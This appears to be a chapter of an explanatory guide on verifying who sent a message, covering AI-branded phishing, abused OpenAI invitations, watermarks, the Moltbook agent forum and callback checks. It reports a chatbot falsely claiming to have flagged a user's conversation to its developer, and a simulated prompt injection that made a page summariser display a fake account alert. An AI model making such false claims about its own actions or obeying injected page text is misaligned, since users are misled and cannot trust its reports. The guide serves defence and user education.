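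The first link in an email may not show where it finally leads either. On 5 May, Microsoft detected 4,500 emails with the display name "ChatGPT", nearly all sent to South Africa. They asked people to update their payment method within seven days or lose their paid subscription. The wider campaign sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day. The button led first to a legitimate service for managing customer records, then through an Amazon tracking domain and a link shortener, and finally to an online shop's website that the criminals had probably broken into. They had put their page in a folder called "ChatGPT". A visitor could tell whose website it was only from the final domain, because whoever controls a website can give its folders any name.

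### Real emails with a stranger's words in them

Real cases closely resemble the $499 notice in a developer's welcome email, one of the constructed cases at the start. The security company Kaspersky (2026) reported in January that scammers were opening accounts on OpenAI's platform and typing their text into the field for the organisation's name, which accepts any combination of symbols. They then entered their victims' email addresses into the "invite your team" feature, and OpenAI's own servers sent the invitations with the scammers' text inside.

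Some of these invitations advertised adult services. Others claimed that a subscription had renewed for a large sum and gave a phone number to cancel it, so that scammers could talk callers into further steps. The one clue for a careful reader was that a notice about a charge doesn't belong in an invitation to join a team. Kaspersky advises people to look up a company's phone number on its website and never to call one given in a suspicious email. This works even if the reader can't tell whether the email is real.

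The attack on Push Security, which makes browser security software, was harder to spot because the text of the email made sense. Jennings (2026) reports in *We coined the poisoned tenant attack in 2023* that several of his colleagues received invitations to an OpenAI organisation called "Push Security Inc". The emails came from noreply@tm.openai.com, the address OpenAI lists for invitations, and passed all the standard authentication checks.

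Each email contained a one-line warning: "The inviter's email domain, gmail.com, does not match your domain, pushsecurity.com". Jennings thinks a single line in a polished email is easy to miss. His staff spotted the attack at once, but he credits their wariness of this exact technique, which the company had described in 2023, rather than the warning. The case therefore doesn't show how well the warning works for people who have never heard of such attacks.

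After discussing it with colleagues, Jennings accepted the invitation from a separate browser. He joined the organisation with one click and no password. The attacker was listed there under the name of Push's chief executive and had made every invited employee an owner. The attacker had also attached a Visa card, which Jennings believes was stolen. With the bill paid, employees would have had no reason to ask who had set up the account. Jennings thinks the attacker hoped staff would start working there and enter source code, customer data or plans, which an administrator could then monitor. He checked the member list and confirmed with each person that nobody else had joined.

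The invitation email carried OpenAI's name, and the organisation it was for carried Push's. SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly showed that OpenAI's servers had sent the email, but an employee needed to know whether Push had set up the organisation. OpenAI's warning was the only part of the email that helped with this, and it wasn't conclusive. A legitimate invitation from an outside consultant with a Gmail address could trigger the same warning, while an attacker who had taken over a Push employee's mailbox would presumably not trigger it.

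Push also set up mail rules to block similar invitations, though rules that are too broad can block genuine ones too. Jennings wants platforms to verify that an organisation owns a domain before letting it use a company's name, and he advises employees to check any invitation through an internal channel before accepting it. The problem extends beyond AI companies. Jennings cites an estimate by Cisco Talos, a security research group, that on one day about 2.89% of the emails sent by GitHub, a website where programmers share code, were part of similar abuse.

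### False notices in the real chat window

Even on the right website, with a valid certificate, a person can read a false statement about the developer. In May 2025, after some 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, a Canadian business owner named Allan Brooks came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that put the world's encryption at risk. When he realised this was untrue, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI.

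ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks asked for proof. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his lawsuit against the company, ChatGPT replied that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session" and that OpenAI's safety teams would review the conversation by hand. It also claimed that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered a flag and that it had raised another itself.

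Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later studied the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. He knew that ChatGPT could not do what it claimed, but he found the claims so convincing that he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler then asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* (Wilkins) quotes Adler describing the replies as "a bunch of false promises". Since a former employee had to ask the company, a user can hardly be expected to tell from the text alone whether such claims are true.

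The claim about an automatic flag was plausible, since OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* confirms that the company uses automated tools to detect harmful content. Those tools may have flagged some of Brooks's messages, but Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports, citing Adler's analysis, that ChatGPT cannot see whether they have raised a flag. Its statement was therefore worthless as evidence, even if it happened to be correct. Asking for proof didn't help, because the proof also came from ChatGPT.

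Like the assistant's invented announcement in the constructed cases, these messages came from the real model but were neither authorized nor true. The false promise also did harm, because a user who believes the company is already dealing with a complaint has less reason to make one.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself. Adler found the answers largely generic, such as advice about personalisation settings. The complaint alleges that a person replied only after several emails and acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the model responds to people in distress.

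Reports reach an AI company through channels separate from the model's text. On its page about reporting content, OpenAI tells users to press the thumbs-down button under a message, choose "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern", or to fill in a form on its website. Some operators give their agents a tool for contacting staff, so a claim like the one Brooks read could be true elsewhere. In that case, the operator's log of tool use or a confirmation from outside the chat would be better evidence than the agent's word.

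An attacker can also get a false notice into the real chat window. In May 2026, the security company Permiso simulated a prompt injection attack on people who ask ChatGPT to summarise a web page in the Firefox browser. The researchers added text to an ordinary-looking page. ChatGPT summarised the page correctly and then continued with the added text, which looked like an alert about the user's account. Permiso argues that any browser summariser is at risk if it displays links or images from an untrusted page without showing clearly where they came from.

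In Permiso's simulation, the alert appeared where users expect to hear from ChatGPT, but a stranger had written it. Users can avoid being deceived by treating an account alert inside a summary as part of the summarised page. If they're worried about the account, they can open its settings without using any link in the alert.

### Official accounts and copies of them

On social media and file-sharing sites, the domain belongs to the platform, so readers have to judge the account. On 24 April 2026, within hours of the Chinese company DeepSeek previewing its V4 model, criminals created a GitHub account called "DeepSeek-V4". Microsoft found that they had copied DeepSeek's logo and real test results, and that their download installed data-stealing software. DeepSeek had no official V4 page on GitHub, which made the fake easier to find. Four days later, the fake was the top Bing result for one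 likely query, above DeepSeek's official page on another site.

The fake page was hosted on github.com itself and included DeepSeek's real test results. It contained no model code, and a single author had made all nine changes to it in one burst, which showed that it was fake. Most people who want to download a program wouldn't look for those signs. A simpler check is to start from the company's own website and follow its link to the download.

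Even a program with a valid signature may be malware. In March, Microsoft found malware disguised as an AI video tool and signed with a certificate that criminals had fraudulently obtained from Microsoft. One run of the campaign targeted more than 66,000 devices before Microsoft revoked the certificate.

A message from an official account can also be fraudulent. In September 2024, scammers took over OpenAI's Newsroom account on X and advertised a nonexistent cryptocurrency token in the company's name. Futurism reported that the posts disappeared after an hour, while the website they promoted stayed online behind a warning of suspected phishing. Firstpost's *Crypto scammers hack OpenAI’s account on X* adds that scammers had promoted the same token in June 2023 through the account of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

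The Newsroom account is on OpenAI's list of official accounts today, so checking the list would not help readers spot a fake post if the account were taken over again. Knowing that OpenAI never discusses customers' accounts over social media would not have helped either, because the scammers were announcing a product. Readers could have looked for the token on OpenAI's website and found no mention of it. In the first minutes after an announcement, that is only weak evidence of a scam, since a company may post before it updates its site, but someone about to send money can wait an hour and check again.

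### Which questions these checks answer

Most of these checks concern origin, and each covers only part of it.

| Check | Origin | Integrity | Authority | Freshness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | The machine may send mail for the envelope sender's domain | No | No | No | No |
| DKIM | A server holding the domain's key signed the email | Yes, for the signed parts | No | Only if the signature has an expiry date, and then loosely | No |
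| DMARC | SPF or DKIM passed for the visible domain | Only if DKIM passed for that domain | No | No | No |
| Company's list of domains | The domain belongs to the company | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's warning about the inviter | The inviter's address is outside the recipient's organisation | No | A hint | No | No |
| Official social media account | The post came from the company's account | No | No | No | No |
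| Real chat window | The text came through the developer's service | No | No | No | No |

If the sender's domain is on the list of domains and the email passes DMARC because of its DKIM signature, the company's mail system signed the email and nobody has changed the signed parts. These checks don't show whether a stranger filled in part of the text or whether the company meant to send the email to this person.

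No check in the table establishes authority or truth, so the recipient has to look outside the message for both. A customer can compare a supposed charge with their account's billing page. An employee who gets an invitation like the one sent to Push should ask whoever manages the firm's software accounts before accepting, since joining took Jennings only one click.

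## Telling whether an AI system wrote a message

Checks on domains and accounts don't show whether a person or a machine wrote a message. This matters most for messages like the forum post from a self-declared runaway AI, which may have no company domain or key to check. A reviewer then needs to know whether an AI system produced the text, and if so, which one and on whose instructions. Proof that a machine wrote the text doesn't make the story true, because anyone can ask a chatbot to write a threat in the voice of an escaped AI.

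### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to a model's output so that a detector can find it later. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described an influential method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several tokens would usually fit. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to randomly split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. A detector with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

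If the lists are equal in size and each token is a whole word, about half the words in an ordinary text will be green by chance. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations, where *T* is the number of words:

```
z = (green − T/2) / √(T/4)

130 green words of 200:   z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.2
 13 green words of 20:    z = (13 − 10) / √5    = 1.3
```

Both texts are 65% green. A person who knows nothing of the lists would reach that share about once in 70,000 texts of the longer length, but about once in eight of the shorter length. At 65% green, a text needs 178 words to reach a *z* of 4, a common threshold. A 20-word message would need 19 green words, so the test can rarely show whether an AI system wrote a short threat or payment request. Even with this strict threshold, a company that screens a great many messages will get some false alarms.

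Google's SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, chooses words by a tournament. The software draws many candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses a secret key to give each one a set of random scores. The candidates compete in pairs over several rounds, and the model writes the winner. The detector looks for unusually high scores across the text. Google tried this on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

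Google warns in its documentation that the SynthID-Text watermark is weaker in factual answers, where the model has few words to choose from, and that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Xia Han and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-Text and found that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, made the watermark much harder to detect.

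A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the message. The model may not use one, the detector may have the wrong key, the text may be too short, or someone may have reworded it. People who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

A watermark is stronger evidence, but someone can fake one too. Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that, by querying a model, an attacker could learn enough about several green-list schemes to forge their watermarks for less than $50. An attacker can avoid that work by asking the real model to write the message.

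### Provenance records and the EU's marking rule

Images and other files can carry a provenance record, which is signed data about how they were made and with what tool. The main standard comes from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. A C2PA record lists facts such as the name of the image generator and any later edits. It also includes a hash of the content, and the tool's maker signs the record, so software can detect unrecorded changes.

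The record is usually stored in the file itself, so it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or copies a paragraph out of a signed document. Many platforms also remove such data when a user uploads a file. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a human was the author, though a valid one does show which tool signed the file.

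Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this requirement from 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed extra time for systems already on the market. Under the first draft of the accompanying voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, providers would combine signed records with invisible watermarks because no single method was reliable enough. Forgers can still send unmarked messages, and a mark that says only "artificial" doesn't identify the system or the person who used it.

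### Logs, shared conversations and attestation

The provider's log is usually better evidence than anything in the text. It can show which account used which model, what the user asked and what the model answered. Outsiders normally can't see the log and have to ask the provider or the account's owner. But a customer's copy of a transcript may contain lines the model never wrote, as OpenAI's rules on "assistant" messages show, so a reviewer needs the provider's record of what the model generated.

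Some chat services let users publish a conversation at a link on the company's website. If the reviewer opens the link and finds the quoted words there, that is much better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone can edit. But the page may leave out instructions that the user gave in their settings, and the user may have prompted the model many times to get the quoted sentence.

Criminals have exploited people's trust in these links. In December 2025, the security company Huntress reported that people searching for help with their Macs had found shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations containing instructions that installed data-stealing software. The links led to the real services. The attackers had got the chatbots to write the instructions and then published them, so confirming that an AI had written the text would not have protected a reader.

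Hardware attestation can show which program ran on a machine. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. If that software also checks the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and signs each answer, an outsider can confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer. This could expose a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model. A user could still tell the model to repeat a sentence without outsiders knowing, unless the signed data also covered the input.

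Attestation also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel systems using equipment that cost under $1,000, in an attack called TEE.fail. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it matters most when the recipient doesn't trust whoever owns the hardware.

### What readers can recognise

Most people are bad at recognising AI writing, but practice seems to help a great deal. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was written by a person or an AI model. Those who rarely used such models did little better than chance. Five people who often used them for writing misjudged only one article by majority vote, even though some of the AI articles had been reworded to avoid detection. A majority vote helps only if the readers don't all make the same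 mistakes.

Most suspicious messages give readers less evidence than a full article does. In a study by Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023), 4,600 participants could not tell which short self-descriptions, such as dating and job profiles, an AI had written. Many took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but a model can easily produce both. Live conversation doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), people chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a certain character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time.

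All these participants had to spot machines among people. Someone who wants to pose as an AI can paste in a chatbot's text, and a skilled reader will correctly conclude that an AI wrote it but still won't know who asked the chatbot to write it.

### Moltbook and its manifestos

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post while people watched. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer and wakes it at intervals. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reported that within a week agents had apparently invented religions and written manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

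Joining the platform did not require proof that an AI would write the posts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program could register an agent with a single request, after which a person confirmed it by email and a post on X. This linked the account to an owner, but the owner could still write the posts.

Strangers could also write posts under an agent's name on Moltbook. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes a database key that its researchers found in the code Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such keys are safe to publish if the database restricts what they allow, but Moltbook had not set those restrictions. The key gave access to the login tokens of about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Wiz also found that people could post as "agents" by sending an ordinary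 web request, and that Moltbook had no way to check whether an agent was an AI.

The researchers reported the problem late on 31 January, and Moltbook soon blocked access to the tokens. Early the next morning, they found that they could still edit any post, and changed a live one to prove it. Moltbook fixed this within minutes. Even the site's own records are weak evidence of who wrote a post made before the fix. The agent, its owner or someone with a stolen token might have written a manifesto posted under the agent's name, and a stranger might have altered it afterwards.

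Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. The company concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). The ratio of agents to owners doesn't show how many posts the owners wrote themselves. Most of the accounts may never have posted, since Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only about 121,000 authors in the first 40 days.

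*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, investigated several of the most shared Moltbook screenshots and found that they either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Anyone who receives such a screenshot should look for the original post before analysing its style.

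Desmarais reports in *AI or human?* that Peter Girnus, an American product manager, wrote on X that he had posed as "Agent #847,291" on Moltbook and posted a viral manifesto promising the end of the "age of humans". Moltbook plainly allowed people to pose as agents, but Desmarais cites no log or other confirmation that Girnus wrote the manifesto. His confession is itself an unverified claim about who wrote a message, and he gains attention if people believe it.

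Agents that did write their own posts still followed their owners' settings. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could tell an agent to despise humanity, and the agent could then write manifestos itself. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes *MIT Technology Review*'s description of the bots' posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, maintained that people can influence the agents but the agents make their own decisions. These views conflict less than they seem to, because an owner can choose an agent's character without choosing the wording of its posts.

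### Timing as evidence

Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to separate self-running agents from those that people prompted by looking at when they posted. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it whenever they like should disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Two accounts with five posts each show how it works:

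```
gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 hours:         mean 4,  standard deviation 0.71,  variation 0.18
gaps of 0.1, 12, 0.4, 3.5 hours:  mean 4,  standard deviation 4.81,  variation 1.20
```

Both accounts post every four hours on average. By Li's thresholds, the one that posts at even intervals is autonomous and the one that posts at uneven intervals is human-influenced. Li used only posts, because agents may reply to a mention at any time, and ignored gaps of less than a second. The 12 February version of his paper covers 226,938 posts over two weeks.

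| Variation | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The shares cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The other 82% of authors had posted too little for Li to classify them.

Posting at regular intervals is good evidence of automation. As *Autoreflection* (2026) points out, no person is likely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. But a simple script can post text that a person wrote, so regular timing doesn't show that an AI wrote it.

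Uneven timing is much weaker evidence of a human author. An agent may post off schedule because someone mentions it, the site limits its requests, or its owner's laptop shuts down. It may also run on schedule without posting. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers' own agents ran every 20 minutes, but the researchers sometimes had to restart sessions by hand, at a faster or slower pace. Disruptions like these could make an agent's posting times uneven even if nobody dictated its posts.

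Events on Moltbook could also distort Li's measure. The site went offline during the period he studied, and he describes no correction for this. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, with nine normal gaps and one of 44 hours while the site is down. Its variation would be 1.5, so Li's method would classify it as "human-influenced". Moltbook also changed the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, according to archived copies of its instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues compared for *Form Without Function*. An agent that posted at every check for two days under each schedule would have a variation of 1.24.

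These effects may help explain why Li's results vary so much with the period measured. In three-day windows, the autonomous share was 47.9% just after the site came back and 39.3% a few days later, compared with 15.3% for the full two weeks. Short windows can also hide irregularity that appears over a longer period, so the higher figures aren't necessarily more accurate.

*Form Without Function* provides a clearer counterexample. Counting posts and comments together, it classed 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of the study as irregular, with a variation of 0.7 or more. Yet the median gap between these accounts' actions was under four minutes, and the busiest account's median was 0.012 seconds over 58,995 actions, which is faster than any person can type. The accounts acted in rapid bursts with long pauses between them, which raises the variation as much as human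 meddling would. Li left out comments, so this doesn't directly test his classification, but it shows that irregular accounts can be fully automated.

### The shutdown test

Li had no posts whose authorship he knew, so he couldn't measure how often his method was right. His main test was to look at which accounts posted first after the shutdown. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's login token, so when the site came back on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. He reasons that accounts run by people returned first because someone was there to reconnect them, which would mean his method had identified them correctly.

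The result shows at most that irregular accounts had more attentive owners. An owner who reconnects an agent within an hour may then leave it to write every post. Li also contradicts himself about which accounts returned first. He explains the high autonomous share after the restart by saying that agents running on a schedule needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before people did. That conflicts with his main result and with his statement that every token had been cancelled.

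Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. An overall share of 36.9% conflicts with the 54.8% that Li reports for the full sample, though it is close to the 37% in an earlier version. He says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in his methods section, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. His introduction gives the start date as 1 February, which would fit the 44 hours, but the site would still have been offline on 2 February, when he counts 101 comments from a group of four accounts. Li acknowledges that he worked under extreme time pressure, relied heavily on AI tools and may have left errors in the paper, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

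Other evidence does not confirm his classification either. In his version of 7 February, Li wrote that timing agreed with independent signs such as post content and owner profiles. Five days later, with more data and a revised method, he found no significant association with either. Between the two versions, the autonomous share fell from 27% to 15.3% and the human-influenced share rose from 37% to 54.8%. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates from posting patterns and profile statements that people steered only about 15–20% of active posters, and that most of the rest were fully autonomous. These estimates may not measure the same thing, since "some human steering" can mean anything from an occasional hint to dictation.

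### Who started the viral themes

Li also searched for the first post on each of six viral themes and classified its author. The first posts about consciousness, the lobster religion "Crustafarianism" and cryptocurrency promotion came from irregular accounts. He attributed a fourth theme, references to "my human", to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The origin of claims about secret languages remained unclear.

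The first anti-human post came from an account with a variation of 0.88, in the unclear range. Li nevertheless judged the theme to be human-driven because its share of posts fell from 0.43% before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. He argues that the manifestos disappeared because they needed people to keep promoting them. But use of the phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li does not attribute that drop to human prompting. A theme can also fade because the news has changed or because advertisers have flooded the site.

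The search was rough because it counted a post as anti-human if it contained words such as "obsolete" or "humans are", which also appear in harmless sentences. The earliest post with a keyword may also not be the one that others copied.

Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove the viral stories, but his data support only the narrower finding that he could not trace any of the six themes to a clearly autonomous account. That is a good reason not to cite the manifestos as evidence of what AI systems want, but it doesn't show that a person wrote any particular one.

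### Automated but not independent

Moltbook also shows why "automated" and "acting on its own" need separate evidence. Four accounts posted 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February, making up about a third of the comments in the first part of Li's data. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four accounts to one operator, though their comments were more varied than he expected. That variety could mean there were several operators or that the instructions were deliberately varied. Software almost certainly posted the comments, and at least one person almost certainly set it up to do so.

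On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became visible. A correct answer can show that the poster has access to a machine that solves puzzles, but a person can have a chatbot solve the puzzle and then submit their own text. In the following week, the share of posts marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The site loosened its rules on following other accounts at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it did not keep spammers out.

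*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that no analysis of a single post can settle whether an agent acted independently. For any post an agent might write by itself, its owner could have given it private instructions that led to the same words at the same time. An observer who sees only the text, timing, votes and replies can't rule this out. The researchers call this a conjecture. Even if it is correct, it rules out only certainty, and one explanation can still be more likely than the other.

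If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, the response is more likely to be its own. A slow response proves nothing, because the agent may have been waiting for its next scheduled check. Even a fast response may follow an earlier instruction. If an agent denounces a court ruling ten seconds after its publication, probably nobody dictated the words, but its owner may have told it a week earlier to denounce whatever the court decided.

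## Confirming a message through a second channel

When a message's wording, headers and timing leave its source in doubt, the recipient can ask the claimed sender about it. The answer is useful only if it comes through a second channel, meaning a way of reaching the claimed sender that the recipient knew before the message came and that does not depend on the message. For example, the recipient can use a phone number from last year's contract but not the one at the bottom of the email, even if that number turns out to be right.

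How reliable a confirmation is depends on whether whoever sent the message could also control the reply. Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails asking it to change a supplier's bank details, and 100 of them are forgeries. If the office replies to each email to ask whether the request is real, the suppliers and forgers all say yes, so a confirmed request still has a 10% chance of being forged. If it instead phones the suppliers on numbers it already had, and forgers have taken over the phone line in two cases, it gets 900 true confirmations and two false ones, so the chance falls to about 0.2%.

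### Calling back

To call back, the recipient ends the conversation, dials a number they already had and asks the claimed sender to state the request. Having the sender state it is safer than reading the amount and account number out to them, because a busy person may agree to details they only half heard. The recipient has to place the call because the number displayed on an incoming call may be false. FINRA's *Deepfakes and Vishing* (2026), a guide from the body that oversees American brokerage firms, describes voicemails in which scammers sound like investment professionals and tell customers to verify their identity by calling a number that the scammers answer.

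A call to the right number can still mislead. A criminal may have persuaded the phone company to move the number to a new SIM card, and would then answer the call. A finance director may confirm a payment because a forger has deceived him too. His confirmation shows that he made the request and, if he is authorized to approve payments, that the request is authorized, but it doesn't show that the invoice is correct. The check also delays a genuine request if the sender can't be reached, for example during a flight.

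In early 2024, Arup, a London-based design firm, lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) because an employee in Hong Kong trusted a video call arranged by fraudsters. The Hong Kong government described the case as a phishing email followed by a fake video conference. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that the call appeared to include Arup's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee put aside his initial suspicions, made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only when he checked with the UK head office. The money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

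The fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips, so nobody in it could respond to the employee. China Daily (2024) adds that they ended the meeting after giving instructions and sent further payment orders by instant message. The same people controlled the email, the video and the chat, though these may have looked like separate sources. A call to head office before the first transfer would have taken minutes and would probably have saved the money, but people under pressure often skip such calls.

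### The FBI's advice on cloned voices

In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (19 December 2025) traces such activity back to 2023 and lists White House staff, Cabinet members and members of Congress among the people impersonated. The targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances.

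The impersonators usually begin with a text about a subject the target knows well, and almost immediately ask to move to an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp. There they may offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. They have also asked for passport copies, money transfers, introductions, or a code that gives them the target's contact list. According to CyberScoop's *FBI says ‘ongoing’ deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials dates back*, they then write to people on the stolen list, sometimes in the name of the person they have just deceived.

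When an impersonator supplies the Signal number, a conversation there is no better evidence of who they are than the first text. Signal's encryption keeps outsiders from reading the conversation but doesn't show who is at the other end. Moving to Signal may still look like a precaution, especially since officials have regularly used it for government business.

The FBI advises people who receive a message claiming to be from an official to find the official's phone number independently and call it. If a known contact writes from a new number, the recipient should check that number through a previously confirmed platform or a trusted source. Having a number beforehand is safer than looking it up after the message arrives, because a search may lead to another fake. In a July 2026 notice about people posing as its staff, the FBI warns that sponsored search results for its crime-reporting site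 usually come from imitators who paid for the placement.

The FBI also tells people to look for distorted hands, wrong shadows, unnatural movements and delays in the voice. This is much weaker advice than calling the official's known number, which works equally well however good the imitation is. The FBI concedes that AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify" and that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. A visible flaw is some evidence of a fake, but a clean recording is hardly evidence that the speaker is real, because a forger can make ten versions and send the best. Genuine calls also lag and distort, so a suspicious listener may reject a real official. The July 2026 notice repeats the May 2025 list of flaws word for word, although the software that makes the fakes has changed since then.

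Asking a caller to do something on camera is a little better. Prakash suggests having them turn their head or pick up a pencil. A recording can't respond to such requests, so this might have exposed the video at Arup. A caller who refuses gives good reason for suspicion. But the FBI now reports that scammers generate video for live chats with supposed executives and police officers, so a caller who does as asked still needs checking.

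### Words agreed beforehand

The FBI and FINRA recommend that families agree on a secret word, which a relative who phones in an emergency must say before anyone sends money. The protection comes from the earlier conversation in which the family chose the word. A forger who wasn't there can't know it, however good the cloned voice is. The call itself is not a second channel, because the caller says the word over the same line.

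A fixed code word protects people only until someone else learns it. Anyone who listens in on one emergency call, or finds a recording of it, can reuse the word as often as they like, just as a stranger can resend an old notice with its valid signature. A forger using a cloned voice can also ask, "It's me, what's our word?" and a frightened parent may answer.

A list of single-use words prevents anyone who overhears a word from reusing it. Suppose two colleagues, Dana and Eli, meet and write two numbered lists of random words, one for each of them, and each keep a copy of both.

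```
     Dana proves herself with    Eli proves himself with
1    walnut                      harbour
2    gravel                      pencil
3    orchid                      trumpet
```

When Dana first phones Eli, she says "walnut", and they both cross it out. An eavesdropper who phones Eli the next day and says "walnut" fails because Eli now expects "gravel". If Dana and Eli picked the words at random from 2,000 and Eli hangs up after one wrong answer, a guess has a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding. The crossed-out words do the same job as the list of used nonces in a machine that checks signed orders.

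The person who makes the call should also give their word first. Otherwise, a forger could phone Dana pretending to be Eli, ask for her next word, and then use it to phone Eli pretending to be Dana. With this rule, the forger has to say "harbour" before Dana tells him anything. Dana should also dial only a number she already had, because a word she reads out to a stranger remains valid until Eli crosses it out. Anyone who photographs the lists gets all the unused words, so Dana and Eli would have to meet and write new lists. A correct word shows Eli only that the caller has Dana's list, and he still has to decide whether Dana may order the payment.

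### Questions that only the real sender can answer

People who haven't agreed on a way to verify each other may still share a memory they can use. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition from an unfamiliar number. The sender claimed to be the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, a caller who convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent then said he was using another phone because the matter was confidential. He wanted the executive to arrange a currency transaction for the deal.

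The executive noticed slight mechanical tones in the voice and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The call ended abruptly. Lepido's account relies on unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits the question with preventing a potentially major loss.

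The question about the book was a good one because the real Vigna would probably remember the answer and a stranger was unlikely to find it. A question about his birthplace or an announced project would have been useless, since a forger can look those up or have an AI system do it during the call. The book would have been a poor choice if Vigna had recommended it by email and the caller could read his mailbox. News reports have since published the title, so nobody at Ferrari can use that question again.

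A caller who can't name the book may be the real Vigna and have forgotten it. One who says he has no time for games may also be genuine, although FINRA lists resistance to identity checks as a warning sign. Calling Vigna's usual number would settle most such cases, and it would be worth doing even after a correct answer if the sum were large.

### One-time codes

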